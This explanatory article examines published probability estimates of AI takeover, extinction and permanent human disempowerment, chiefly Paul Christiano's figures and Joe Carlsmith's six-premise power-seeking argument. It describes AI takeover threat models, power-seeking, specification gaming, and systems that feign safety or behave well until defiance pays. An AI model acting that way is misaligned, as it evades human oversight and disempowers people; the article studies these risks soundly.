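# Estimates of permanent human disempowerment by AI that stops short of human extinction

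## What permanent disempowerment means and how it is separated from extinction

Researchers have for some years tried to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) ends in catastrophe for humanity. Most of these estimates concern misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. Money, computing power and political influence are useful for almost any aim, so a capable system with the wrong aims might gather a great deal of each, and humans might never get it back. Specialists disagree about how seriously to take this threat. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that, among the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science, Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

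Extinction would end human control of the future, but people might also lose control to AI permanently and survive, perhaps in comfort, under systems they can neither overrule nor replace. Some forecasters count only extinction in their estimates, but forecasters often include both outcomes.

### The outcomes

An AI takeover happens when AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power over the world, whether or not anyone dies. Authors differ on what counts. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt excludes power that the AIs acquire by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the bargain. He also excludes futures in which digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) places fewer limits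 on how power is gained, and says a misaligned system might gain it largely by supplying valuable goods and services. He also does not require a single AI to rule. He observes that chimpanzees have very little say in the world even though no one person or institution rules it, and that humans could end up in the same position relative to many competing AI systems.

Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses control over its future and cannot regain it. A lasting AI takeover would cause this, but so might a process in which no system seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could replace human labour and thinking step by step in the economy, culture and the state, and so weaken the influence people now have over all three through voting and consumer choice. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count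 the loss of control as permanent only when no realistic way back remains. They say that handing decisions to machines is not enough, since people may keep both the right to decide otherwise and the means to replace the machines. They add that permanent disempowerment could occur while humanity survives and prospers materially.

What people lose also varies. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer find food and shelter, form social ties and build decent lives for themselves. In his third category, disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole stops influencing the decisions that shape civilisation. This comes closest to what forecasters of permanent disempowerment have in mind. It is possible without incapacitation, so people could be well fed and sociable and still have lost their influence over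 humanity's future.

Extinction means that no human remains alive. Greenblatt counts it only if literally every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He does not count people who agree to have their minds digitised as dead, or a humanity that makes an informed choice to die out as extinct. He does count as dead anyone whom an AI has altered without consent into somebody extremely different, so humanity would be extinct on his definition if this happened to everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki note the borderline case of a population that can no longer reproduce, which is not extinct while its members live. A forecast that "most humans die" is also different from a forecast of extinction, since a disaster that killed nine people in ten would leave roughly 800 million alive.

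Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future that has become inescapable: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but fixed in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Disempowerment with survivors will mostly count as dystopia, if it is an existential catastrophe at all. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that extinction is the most striking and graspable form of existential risk, which may help explain why discussions of existential risk so easily narrow to extinction.

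Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues against defining existential catastrophe simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, so at most premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Such a definition would also exclude, for example, an oppressive regime that used advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. One alternative she develops would include any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Carlsmith more loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths that civilisation could realistically take. He includes "realistically" because an excellent future might remain open to an AI system in the sense that it could choose one, even if it never will.

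Under definitions like these, the term includes a value judgement, so two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it qualifies. Carlsmith thinks unintended permanent disempowerment would very probably qualify, but he allows that someone who expected misaligned systems to build a good world might disagree. Greaves notes that permanence is also hard to establish, because people living just after a takeover that looked permanent could not be certain that it was. A forecaster who gives a probability of permanent disempowerment is therefore also predicting whether anyone will reverse it later.

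### Three uses of one word

Authors disagree about whether extinction counts as a form of disempowerment. Carlsmith counts it. The central event in his six-premise argument is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and he lists extinction among the ways AI systems might bring that about. If disempowerment is any lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future, then extinction qualifies. An author who uses the word this way can still expect most of the probability to fall on extinction, on the ground that an AI with no need of human labour gains little by keeping people alive and removes a possible source of interference by killing them. That is a claim about how AI systems would behave, and it needs an argument separate from the definition.

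Other writers exclude extinction from disempowerment and sort futures into three levels: eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. In eutopia, people have the resources and freedom to keep developing, with no fixed limit on how much they can come to matter in the long run. In disempowerment, people survive and may live pleasantly, but only within the limits the AIs set. Separating the levels makes it clear which outcome an argument addresses. An argument that AIs would probably spare us, for example, addresses the fear of extinction but not the fear of disempowerment. The separation also makes it easier to see that people disagree about what counts as "doom". Many already feel that they have little power over the world and get along well enough, so they may not regard such a future as doom.

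Bales likewise sets extinction aside to study disempowerment, but grants that each affects the other. Disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against extinction, namely that people who care about human survival now make many of the decisions. Extinction would plausibly end human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki treat disempowerment and extinction as endpoints that may overlap but are not equivalent.

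AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks for a single probability of either human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Because of the word "similarly", a respondent who thinks a comfortable life under AI rule would be much better than extinction might reasonably leave that outcome out of the estimate.

The informal term p(doom), meaning a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, makes matters worse because people quote these figures without the question that the person was answering. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces Wikipedia's list of experts' p(doom) figures as probabilities of human extinction, although the Wikipedia definition in the paper's own footnote refers to "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The list gives 50 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, based on an exchange in which an interviewer asked whether he was optimistic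 that we could find a way forward that is good for humanity, and Hinton replied that he was "kind of 50-50 on that". Humanity could fail to find a good way forward in many ways other than extinction.

### From a takeover estimate to the share with survivors

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Almost every number in this field is a credence, and Carlsmith describes his own overall estimate as highly unstable. A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The probability of extinction given takeover can be high even when extinction is unlikely, because takeover itself may be unlikely.

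Surveys collect many probability estimates and report one or two summary figures. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If three respondents answered 0, 15 and 60 percent, the median would be 15 percent and the mean 25 percent. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median.

With these terms in hand, the probability that AI takes over and some people survive is

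P(takeover with survivors) = P(takeover) × (1 − P(extinction given takeover)).

The bracketed term is the share of takeovers that at least some people survive. The total for disempowerment with survivors also includes cases in which humanity permanently loses control without a takeover and does not die out. The formula gives a wrong result if its two inputs come from authors who define takeover differently or allow different lengths of time for extinction to follow. People alive ten years after a takeover may have no living descendants two centuries later. "Survivors" can mean everyone or only a few thousand people.

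Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 20 percent probability, and extinction given takeover a 40 percent probability. Extinction through takeover then has a probability of 8 percent (0.20 × 0.40), and takeover with survivors has a probability of 12 percent (0.20 × 0.60). Suppose the forecaster also gives 5 percent to a gradual and permanent loss of control, without a takeover, that people survive. Disempowerment with survivors then totals 17 percent. If the forecaster sees no other way for AI to kill everyone, "extinction or permanent disempowerment" has a probability of 25 percent, and about two thirds of that comes from futures in which people survive.

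Now suppose that the forecaster had published only the 25 percent. Neither extinction nor disempowerment with survivors can be more probable than that, since each is part of the total, but the figure does not show how the total divides between them. A forecaster who was convinced that such a catastrophe would kill everyone and one who was convinced that it would always leave survivors could both have answered 25 percent. Recovering the split requires a separate estimate for extinction or a conditional probability.

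If a survey also asks about extinction alone, subtracting a person's answer from their credence in the two outcomes together gives their credence in disempowerment with survivors. For example, 25 percent less 8 percent leaves 17 percent. Subtraction also works for means if the same people answered both questions, but it doesn't work for medians. If, among the three respondents who answered 0, 15 and 60 percent, the one who said 60 was thinking only of extinction and the one who said 15 only of disempowerment with survivors, the median credence is zero for each outcome but 15 percent for the two together. The means, 20 percent for extinction and 5 percent for disempowerment with survivors, add up to the combined mean of 25 percent.

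Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, similarly reasons about bounds on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Freitas Groff sets starting odds using classes of events to which an AGI takeover or an extinction caused by AGI might belong. On these odds, the expected degree of AGI control over the world far exceeds the chance of human extinction, and existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should fall somewhere between the two. Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough, and an expected degree of control is not quite a probability of takeover. The definitions would still lead us to expect this ordering, because AI could have some control without causing a catastrophe, and people could survive some catastrophes.

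### What to check in an estimate

Estimates can differ in the outcomes they count, the causes they include, the deadlines they set and the events they assume have already happened, so a reader should check all four before comparing them. An estimate may count futures in which all humans are dead, most are dead, people live on without control, or some mixture of these. Carlsmith's estimate covers misaligned systems that seek power but leaves out cases in which AI empowers the wrong humans, although, as Bales notes, a small group that used AI to seize power would disempower everybody else. Deadlines can matter as much as outcomes or causes. Carlsmith's is 2070, whereas Greenblatt allows three centuries after a takeover for the last human to die. A probability of extinction given takeover is not a forecast of extinction, because it assumes the takeover. Similarly, a probability that assumes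 very powerful AI has arrived does not measure the chance that it will arrive by a given year.

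## Paul Christiano's estimates of takeover, mass death and irreversible failure

In April 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for an AI takeover, for the death of most people and for a permanently damaged future, largely because people had misinterpreted a few figures he gave on a podcast. At the time he ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. He had previously led OpenAI's language model alignment team, and he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

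### Two distinctions

Christiano thought that people often misunderstood him because they conflated dying with having a bad future. He saw a good chance of bad futures without extinction, such as ones in which AI systems take over but leave people alive. He defined a takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and humans have failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. Under this definition, AI systems that cared slightly about people could still take over, and that slight concern might be enough to keep people alive. He allowed that such a future might not be objectively terrible, but humanity would have given up control over its destiny, which he expected to be pretty bad on average.

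He also distinguished deaths caused directly by AI from later deaths to which it contributes indirectly. AI might kill nobody directly but speed up technological change so much that something else, such as a more destructive war, soon kills people. Christiano would not describe those deaths as "from AI", though he doubted that most people would find the difference comforting.

### The estimates

Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. Of this, 15 percentage points are for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, including any takeover before human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7 points are for the case where the AI that humans build does not take over but builds smarter AI, and a takeover happens later.

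Christiano estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those percentage points, and other causes, such as war or terrorism, account for 9.

His largest number, 46 percent, is the probability that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years. He reached it by adding 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without takeover and 15 for other failures, in which people drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments. The table divides all futures into five non-overlapping groups.

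| Outcome | Probability | Do at least half of all people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | No |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% (22 − 11) | Yes |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | No |
| Humanity damages its future irreversibly in another way | 15% | Yes |
| None of these | 54% (100 − 46) | Yes |

Just over half of Christiano's 46 percent estimate for irreversible failure (24 points) comes from futures in which AI never takes power. One reader asked what to call the total, since "AI risk" no longer seemed to fit. The reader's own estimate of it was 80 to 90 percent, and they had thought Christiano's was closer to 20 percent than to 50.

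The 54 percent in the last row includes bad futures as long as they are reversible. Another reader imagined a single immortal human who uses AI to hold all political power for a thousand years, after which civilisation gets another chance. That future would be dreadful but reversible, so it would count towards the 54 percent.

### How much of the total leaves survivors

In the table, takeovers that most people survive account for 11 percent and other irreversible failures for 15 percent. Together these make up 26 percent, so most people are still alive in more than half of Christiano's 46 percent.

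These figures are lower bounds for futures in which anyone is still alive. Christiano confirmed that by "most" he meant more than half of humanity, so the 11 percent for deadly takeovers includes cases in which 40 percent of people, or over three billion, survive under AI rule. The probability of takeover with survivors therefore ranges from 11 percent, if every deadly takeover kills everyone, to 22 percent, if none does.

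The 9 percent is harder to classify because Christiano described it in one line as most humans dying and in another as extinction. He later said he had been imprecise because he had assumed that, without a takeover, the two were about equally likely. If the whole 9 percent is extinction, the probability of irreversible failure with at least some survivors is between 26 and 37 percent (46 − 9).

He added that his probability of most people dying was fairly close to his expected fatalities, the average share of people who die. This does not establish his probability of extinction. The average could be 20 percent because everyone dies in a fifth of futures and nobody dies in the rest, or because many people survive in that fifth and a minority die in some of the other futures.

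Deaths after the first decade could reduce the number of survivors. One reader supposed, for illustration, that in a further 3 percent of futures a takeover killed most people only after the ten years. Most people would then die in 14 of the 22 percentage points of takeover probability, or 64 percent of takeovers, instead of half. Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI, but this doesn't indicate how long people would survive under a takeover. The 11 percent is a lower bound on the probability of takeover with people alive at the end of the decade, but it may be too high for survival over the three centuries that Ryan Greenblatt allows.

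The 26 percent includes outcomes other than disempowerment by AI, such as a permanent dystopia with human rulers or an unwise commitment that humanity binds itself to while still in charge. Some of the 15 percent might be gradual disempowerment by AI, but Christiano did not say how much. His estimate for permanent disempowerment by AI with survivors is therefore 11 percent plus an unknown part of the 15 percent.

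Extinction does not necessarily make up most of a high p(doom). According to one reader, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12 percent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at no less than 9 percent, so extinction makes up at least three quarters of his total. For Christiano, the death of most people makes up 43 percent of the total (20 of 46 percentage points), and extinction presumably makes up less. His p(doom) is almost four times Buterin's, but their estimates of extinction differ much less.

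### Why people might survive, and why he did not dwell on it

When a reader remarked that these numbers implied a good chance of surviving a takeover, Christiano replied that survival depends mainly on whether AI systems care a little about humans. He thought they might plausibly care for several reasons, including commonsense morality and messy values. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, makes this case at greater length.

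*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them for the energy in the biosphere and to stop them from building a rival. In a comment on the post, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99, in line with his estimates of 22 percent for a takeover and 11 percent for one in which most people die. He thought indifference was a less likely cause of death than three others. The most likely was conflict between powerful AI systems, because a lead of a few days could win one of them a much larger share of all resources, and any system that slowed down to keep the Earth habitable would lose out. Weaker systems might kill many people during the takeover, by carrying out threats or because they had no gentler way to make humans harmless. Finally, an AI might have a goal that leaves no room for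 people, such as turning the whole planet into a data centre.

The post's author doubted that AI systems would fight long wars over resources. He thought he and Christiano disagreed about this because they had different views on how easily a single AI could gain a decisive lead. If one system wins quickly, Christiano's main reason for expecting mass death is much weaker. The author still expected people to die, because he thought it very hard to make an AI care about them even a little.

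Christiano said he had not thought much about the split between death and survival, which hardly affected what he chose to work on. He would find billions of deaths unacceptable at a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, and he also wanted humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, which a takeover would prevent whether or not people survived. Another participant in the discussion replied to the post's author that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant future. The split matters a great deal to those people, and an estimate that covers only takeover does not give the chance that they will be killed.

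### How much weight the numbers can bear

Christiano called the estimates best guesses and said he had no calibrated model behind them. He asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, which is less precision than it takes to tell 20 percent from 30 percent. He also said his answers changed from day to day, and that he might say 50 percent one day, 66 percent the next and 33 percent the day after. Only the 15 percent estimate, for takeover by AI that humans build, had much to do with his job. He did not recommend deferring to that estimate, and especially not to the others.

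The 11 percent for takeover with most people alive comes from subtracting one of these guesses from another, and neither is the one closest to his work. The figure is too rough to distinguish from 9 or 13 percent, but it does reflect his view that a takeover is about as likely to spare most people as to kill them.

Christiano's estimates already allow for the efforts people will make to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who thought disaster at least 95 percent likely without radical social change asked about a world in which those efforts fail or never happen. Christiano first suggested about 50 percent for takeover with no policy effort. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50 percent was for takeover by AI that humans build if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15 percent in his main estimate. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he would put the probability of takeover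 at perhaps 80 to 90 percent, although he doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent scenario. Much of his uncertainty was about whether the technical problem is hard. He told the reader that anyone confident that the problem is real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures.

Another commenter answered with a rough estimate that also leaves many survivors. The commenter thought it 60 percent likely that people would solve alignment before an AI became able to take over the world, given that one of the two happened, and 40 percent likely that the takeover would come first. The commenter also gave 10 percent to human misuse of AI causing an existential catastrophe, and set aside 33 percent for "Knightian" uncertainty, here the chance that events would not fit any of these categories. The totals were 24 percent for takeover, 31 percent for doom and 36 percent for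 things turning out fine. They follow if the misuse and takeover estimates apply only to the 67 percent that remains:

P(takeover) = 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24 percent

P(doom) = 24 percent + (0.67 × 0.10) ≈ 31 percent

In about half of the takeovers the commenter had in mind, many people live pretty reasonable lives. Those takeovers make up about 12 percent of all futures. Subtracting them from the 31 percent leaves 19 percent, which is within the commenter's range of 15 to 20 percent for everyone dying. The 12 percent is very close to Christiano's 11, but the two measure different things. Christiano counted only whether people survive a takeover, not whether they live reasonably well, and the commenter's "many" could be far fewer than half of humanity. The similarity also adds little support, since the commenter guessed that the numbers were close mainly because explicit credences in this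 field carry so little information.

The commenter's main difference from Christiano was a belief that the world is robust against catastrophes other than takeover. Christiano replied that he thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, because nothing outside civilisation would correct its course. The commenter agreed. Christiano added that his credences did little more than quantify this basic stance.

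### From a podcast remark to an apocalypse

In *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, a *Bankless* podcast interview dated 22 April 2023, Christiano gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and "maybe" a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. The first figure is close to his written estimate of 11 percent for a takeover in which most people die, and the second is close to his written estimate of 46 percent for an irreversibly damaged future.

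Press coverage mostly blurred this difference. Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* (Al-Sibai) quoted the first remark correctly, but its headline gave only the top of the range and replaced the outcome with "apocalypse", which is vaguer and more frightening. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* presented the other figure as a 50 percent chance of "the doom of humankind". Readers would naturally take that to mean that everyone dies, but in Christiano's own breakdown, most people survive in more than half of the corresponding 46 percent. Christiano had used the word "doom" himself, so he was partly responsible for the confusion. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) did better, keeping both the takeover and the deaths in its headline.

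The podcast's hosts were also imprecise about the first figure. Hoffman's article promoting the episode, *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, described the 10 to 20 percent as the chance that misaligned AI leads to a catastrophic outcome for the human race. Many people would count a takeover with survivors as catastrophic, but Christiano's figure for all takeovers is 22 percent. Before the interview, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed "10 - 20%" beside his name in a discussion that opens with the risk of human extinction.

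### What he has said since

Christiano's public warnings have become more urgent. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers built it without more robust alignment, and wrote that most people "could die" if that happened. He gave no probability for the deaths, and again warned that his numbers did not come from a precise model. Axios quoted the warning in an article about human extinction, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but left out both percentages.

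The 15 percent is hard to compare with the 22 percent from 2023 because the older estimates count from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that is, while the newer ones count from September 2026. Someone who had believed the 22 percent estimate all along could have reached the newer estimate of 15 percent over three years just by coming to expect powerful AI much sooner.

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he now described a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and "call[ing] the shots", with even a president who wanted to stop them as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. This description doesn't specify whether the AI systems share human values, so taken literally it would include benevolent rulers. He can hardly have meant to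 include them, since he called the situation terrible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable.

He also told the audience that for most of them, an AI accident was "the most likely reason they will die", according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). The most likely cause of death can still have a probability well below half, because there are many other possible causes. Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim.

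Other figures from the same month combine outcomes that Christiano had separated in 2023. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. The enslaved would be survivors of a takeover, and collateral damage might not involve a takeover. He also compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. The figure in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) is likewise conditional on AI companies failing to take proactive steps. Both of these conditional estimates resemble the 50 percent he gave in 2023 for a world that makes no effort to avoid takeover, and neither is an overall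 forecast.

In a podcast interview the following week, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about the risk of AI systems "taking over or disempowering humanity". Christiano said that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned this comparison into a point estimate, which makes it look as though Christiano's estimate had more than doubled since September. It may have risen, since he mentioned a recent run of mathematical results from AI systems as one reason for his change of view. But his remark is also consistent with his September estimate of 4 percent, which is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent when compared by ratio: 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1.

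None of these 2026 figures separates takeovers that people survive from those that kill them. If half of all takeovers still left most people alive, as in his 2023 estimates, the 15 percent over three years would imply a 7 or 8 percent chance of a takeover that most people survive. Christiano has not endorsed that calculation, and the old ratio may not hold for a takeover that comes so soon. In 2023 he thought weak AI systems might have to kill many people to win.

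## Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of human disempowerment

Carlsmith divided the path to one outcome, the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone by 2070, into six steps and estimated the probability of each, whereas Christiano guessed at whole outcomes. Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. He put the overall probability at about 5 percent. That figure covers both futures in which people die and futures in which they live, and he did not say how much of it belongs to each.

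### The systems he has in mind

The estimate concerns AI systems with three properties. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It need not be good at all of these, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, and some systems that meet it might pose little threat, so it is closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one.

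Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does this, but a thermostat does not. A language model that only writes a business plan on request doesn't either, because it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

A planner is strategically aware if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo is not strategically aware because its model covers only the Go board.

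A system with all three properties can recognise that power would help it and can act on that. The same means, such as money or self-preservation, tend to help achieve very different objectives, which is known as instrumental convergence. Carlsmith gives a rudimentary example from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The AIs learned to seize and lock the movable blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or for finding the hiders. By contrast, a system that runs a power grid and wrongly deprives one town of electricity may do a lot of harm, but people can correct it unless it also tries to gain power or resist removal.

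### The six premises

Carlsmith calls a system "PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if faulty objectives never lead it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. Full PS-alignment would have to hold in any physically possible situation, but in his premises Carlsmith uses the weaker standard of practical PS-alignment, which has to hold only for the inputs the system actually receives. Each premise assumes the ones before it are true.

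| | Premise, by 2070 | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% |
| 2 | "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% |
| 3 | Developers will find it "much harder to develop APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned" in use than to develop ones that would not be, "but which are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% |
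| 4 | Some of the systems in use will meet inputs "where they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", together causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5 | This behaviour "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" | 40% |
| 6 | "This will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% |

The 65 percent for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's model, which starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 at more than 65 percent. In a 2017 survey, the median AI expert's probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30 or above 50 percent, depending on the question, but the median for the full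 automation of labour by the same year was only 3 or 10 percent. Carlsmith gave the specific survey numbers little weight.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in the second premise. If people want tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Developers might likewise end up with APS systems because the most efficient training methods produce them, or because planning and awareness emerge in sophisticated systems even if no one aims for them. He assigns the premise 80 percent mainly because many valuable jobs, such as running a company, seem to need a system that can plan and understands its situation. Most of the other 20 percent covers the possibility that these jobs don't need such a system. Separate systems might instead propose business plans, predict their earnings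 and judge whether they are legal, although they could together amount to an APS system. Carlsmith was wary of his own intuitions here, because people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI will need for a task.

Carlsmith was least sure how to think about the third premise. He thought full PS-alignment looked very difficult. Developers often train a system on a stand-in for what they want, and the system may do well on the stand-in without achieving the real goal. For example, an AI that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even training on a perfect measure of success may give a system the wrong objective. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to look for green arrows. But practical PS-alignment might be much easier, since developers can restrict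 a system's abilities, the time span of its goals and the situations it faces, and penalising visible power-seeking in training may help a lot. He also doubted that many dangerous systems would look attractive enough to use. A system could pretend to be safe, but it would have to care about being deployed and avoid being caught by people who will be watching for such deception.

Once such systems exist and people are tempted to use them, Carlsmith thought serious failures more likely than not. Some developers are less careful than others, and they put pressure on the rest. He was also pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a precedent. But smaller failures should serve as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake, which would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina.

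Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the loss of all human power. After a major failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or ban whole classes of system. People have held back from technologies before, including human cloning. But some corrections would leave the underlying problem in place. Penalising an AI for lying, for example, may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. Safer methods may also cost more, which would leave cautious developers behind. And a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years until open defiance was worth the risk.

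The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the middle steps of Carlsmith's argument. He grants that power would be useful to agents with many different goals, but says it doesn't follow that they would pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To support the later premises, he argues, one must show that AI systems will care so little about human disempowerment that they will accept it to gain power. Thorstad thinks the standard examples of misalignment, many of them from very simple systems, fall far short of showing this. When he asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds.

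The refusal is weak evidence because a deceptive system would give the same answer, and Carlsmith had already said that the hard part is getting AI systems to pursue what people want, not getting them to understand it. Thorstad makes a stronger objection when he asks for an argument about how severe the power-seeking would be. The third premise covers any tendency to seek power in unintended ways, however mild, and Carlsmith deals with severity mainly through the probabilities he assigns to the fourth and fifth premises.

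Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) provides some evidence on severity. She found many cases of AI systems that met an objective as literally stated but not its purpose, and no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI. One study in her review found that when developers specify a goal badly, more capable agents stray further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly. This is in some tension with Thorstad's expectation that such errors will shrink as systems improve, though he was writing about a somewhat different kind of error.

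### Multiplying the credences

The first five premises give the probability that misaligned AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone by 2070, and the sixth turns it into a probability of existential catastrophe:

P(permanent disempowerment) = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 5.4 percent

P(existential catastrophe) = 5.4 percent × 0.95 ≈ 5.1 percent

Carlsmith published only the final figure, rounded to 5 percent. He said he would probably add one or two percentage points for cases of power-seeking that don't fit all six premises, such as a system that escapes before anyone decides to deploy it. As a check, he also compressed the argument into three premises, with credences of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He did this partly because of the worry that multiplying many steps biases the answer, which some of his reviewers later raised.

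Carlsmith's estimate is much less precise than the arithmetic suggests. When he put low and high values into the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. The gap between 5.4 and 5.1 percent is therefore far too small to be meaningful as a forecast, but the distinction matters here because 5.4 percent is the probability of disempowerment, while 5.1 percent is the probability of disempowerment that is also an existential catastrophe.

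In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen above 10 percent. He did not publish new credences for the premises, so the ones in the text no longer multiply to his total. If the increase came from the scenarios in his argument, his probability of permanent disempowerment had also passed 10 percent, since every catastrophe of that kind includes a disempowerment. He also seems to have changed more than his view of how fast AI would advance. With the first two premises at 100 percent and the other four unchanged, the product is only 9.9 percent, so he must have raised at least one of the later premises or allowed more for scenarios the six premises don't cover.

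AI progress up to 2026 bears most directly on those first two premises. Developers now build and sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. If a reader took these agents and the mathematical results that impressed Christiano as proof of both premises, they would arrive at the same 9.9 percent. Progress also bears on the third and fourth premises, because the behaviour of today's agents is better evidence about alignment than that of the systems Hadshar could review in 2023.

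Carlsmith's next public estimate was vaguer. In November 2025 he moved to the AI developer Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying "the entire future of the human species". He gave no deadline or breakdown, and he did not limit the figure to AI systems that seek power. Because "double-digit" could mean anything from 10 to 99 percent, the figure doesn't show whether his estimate had changed since 2022. He said that a year spent working out the most promising plan for alignment had made him more pessimistic. He summed up the plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us.

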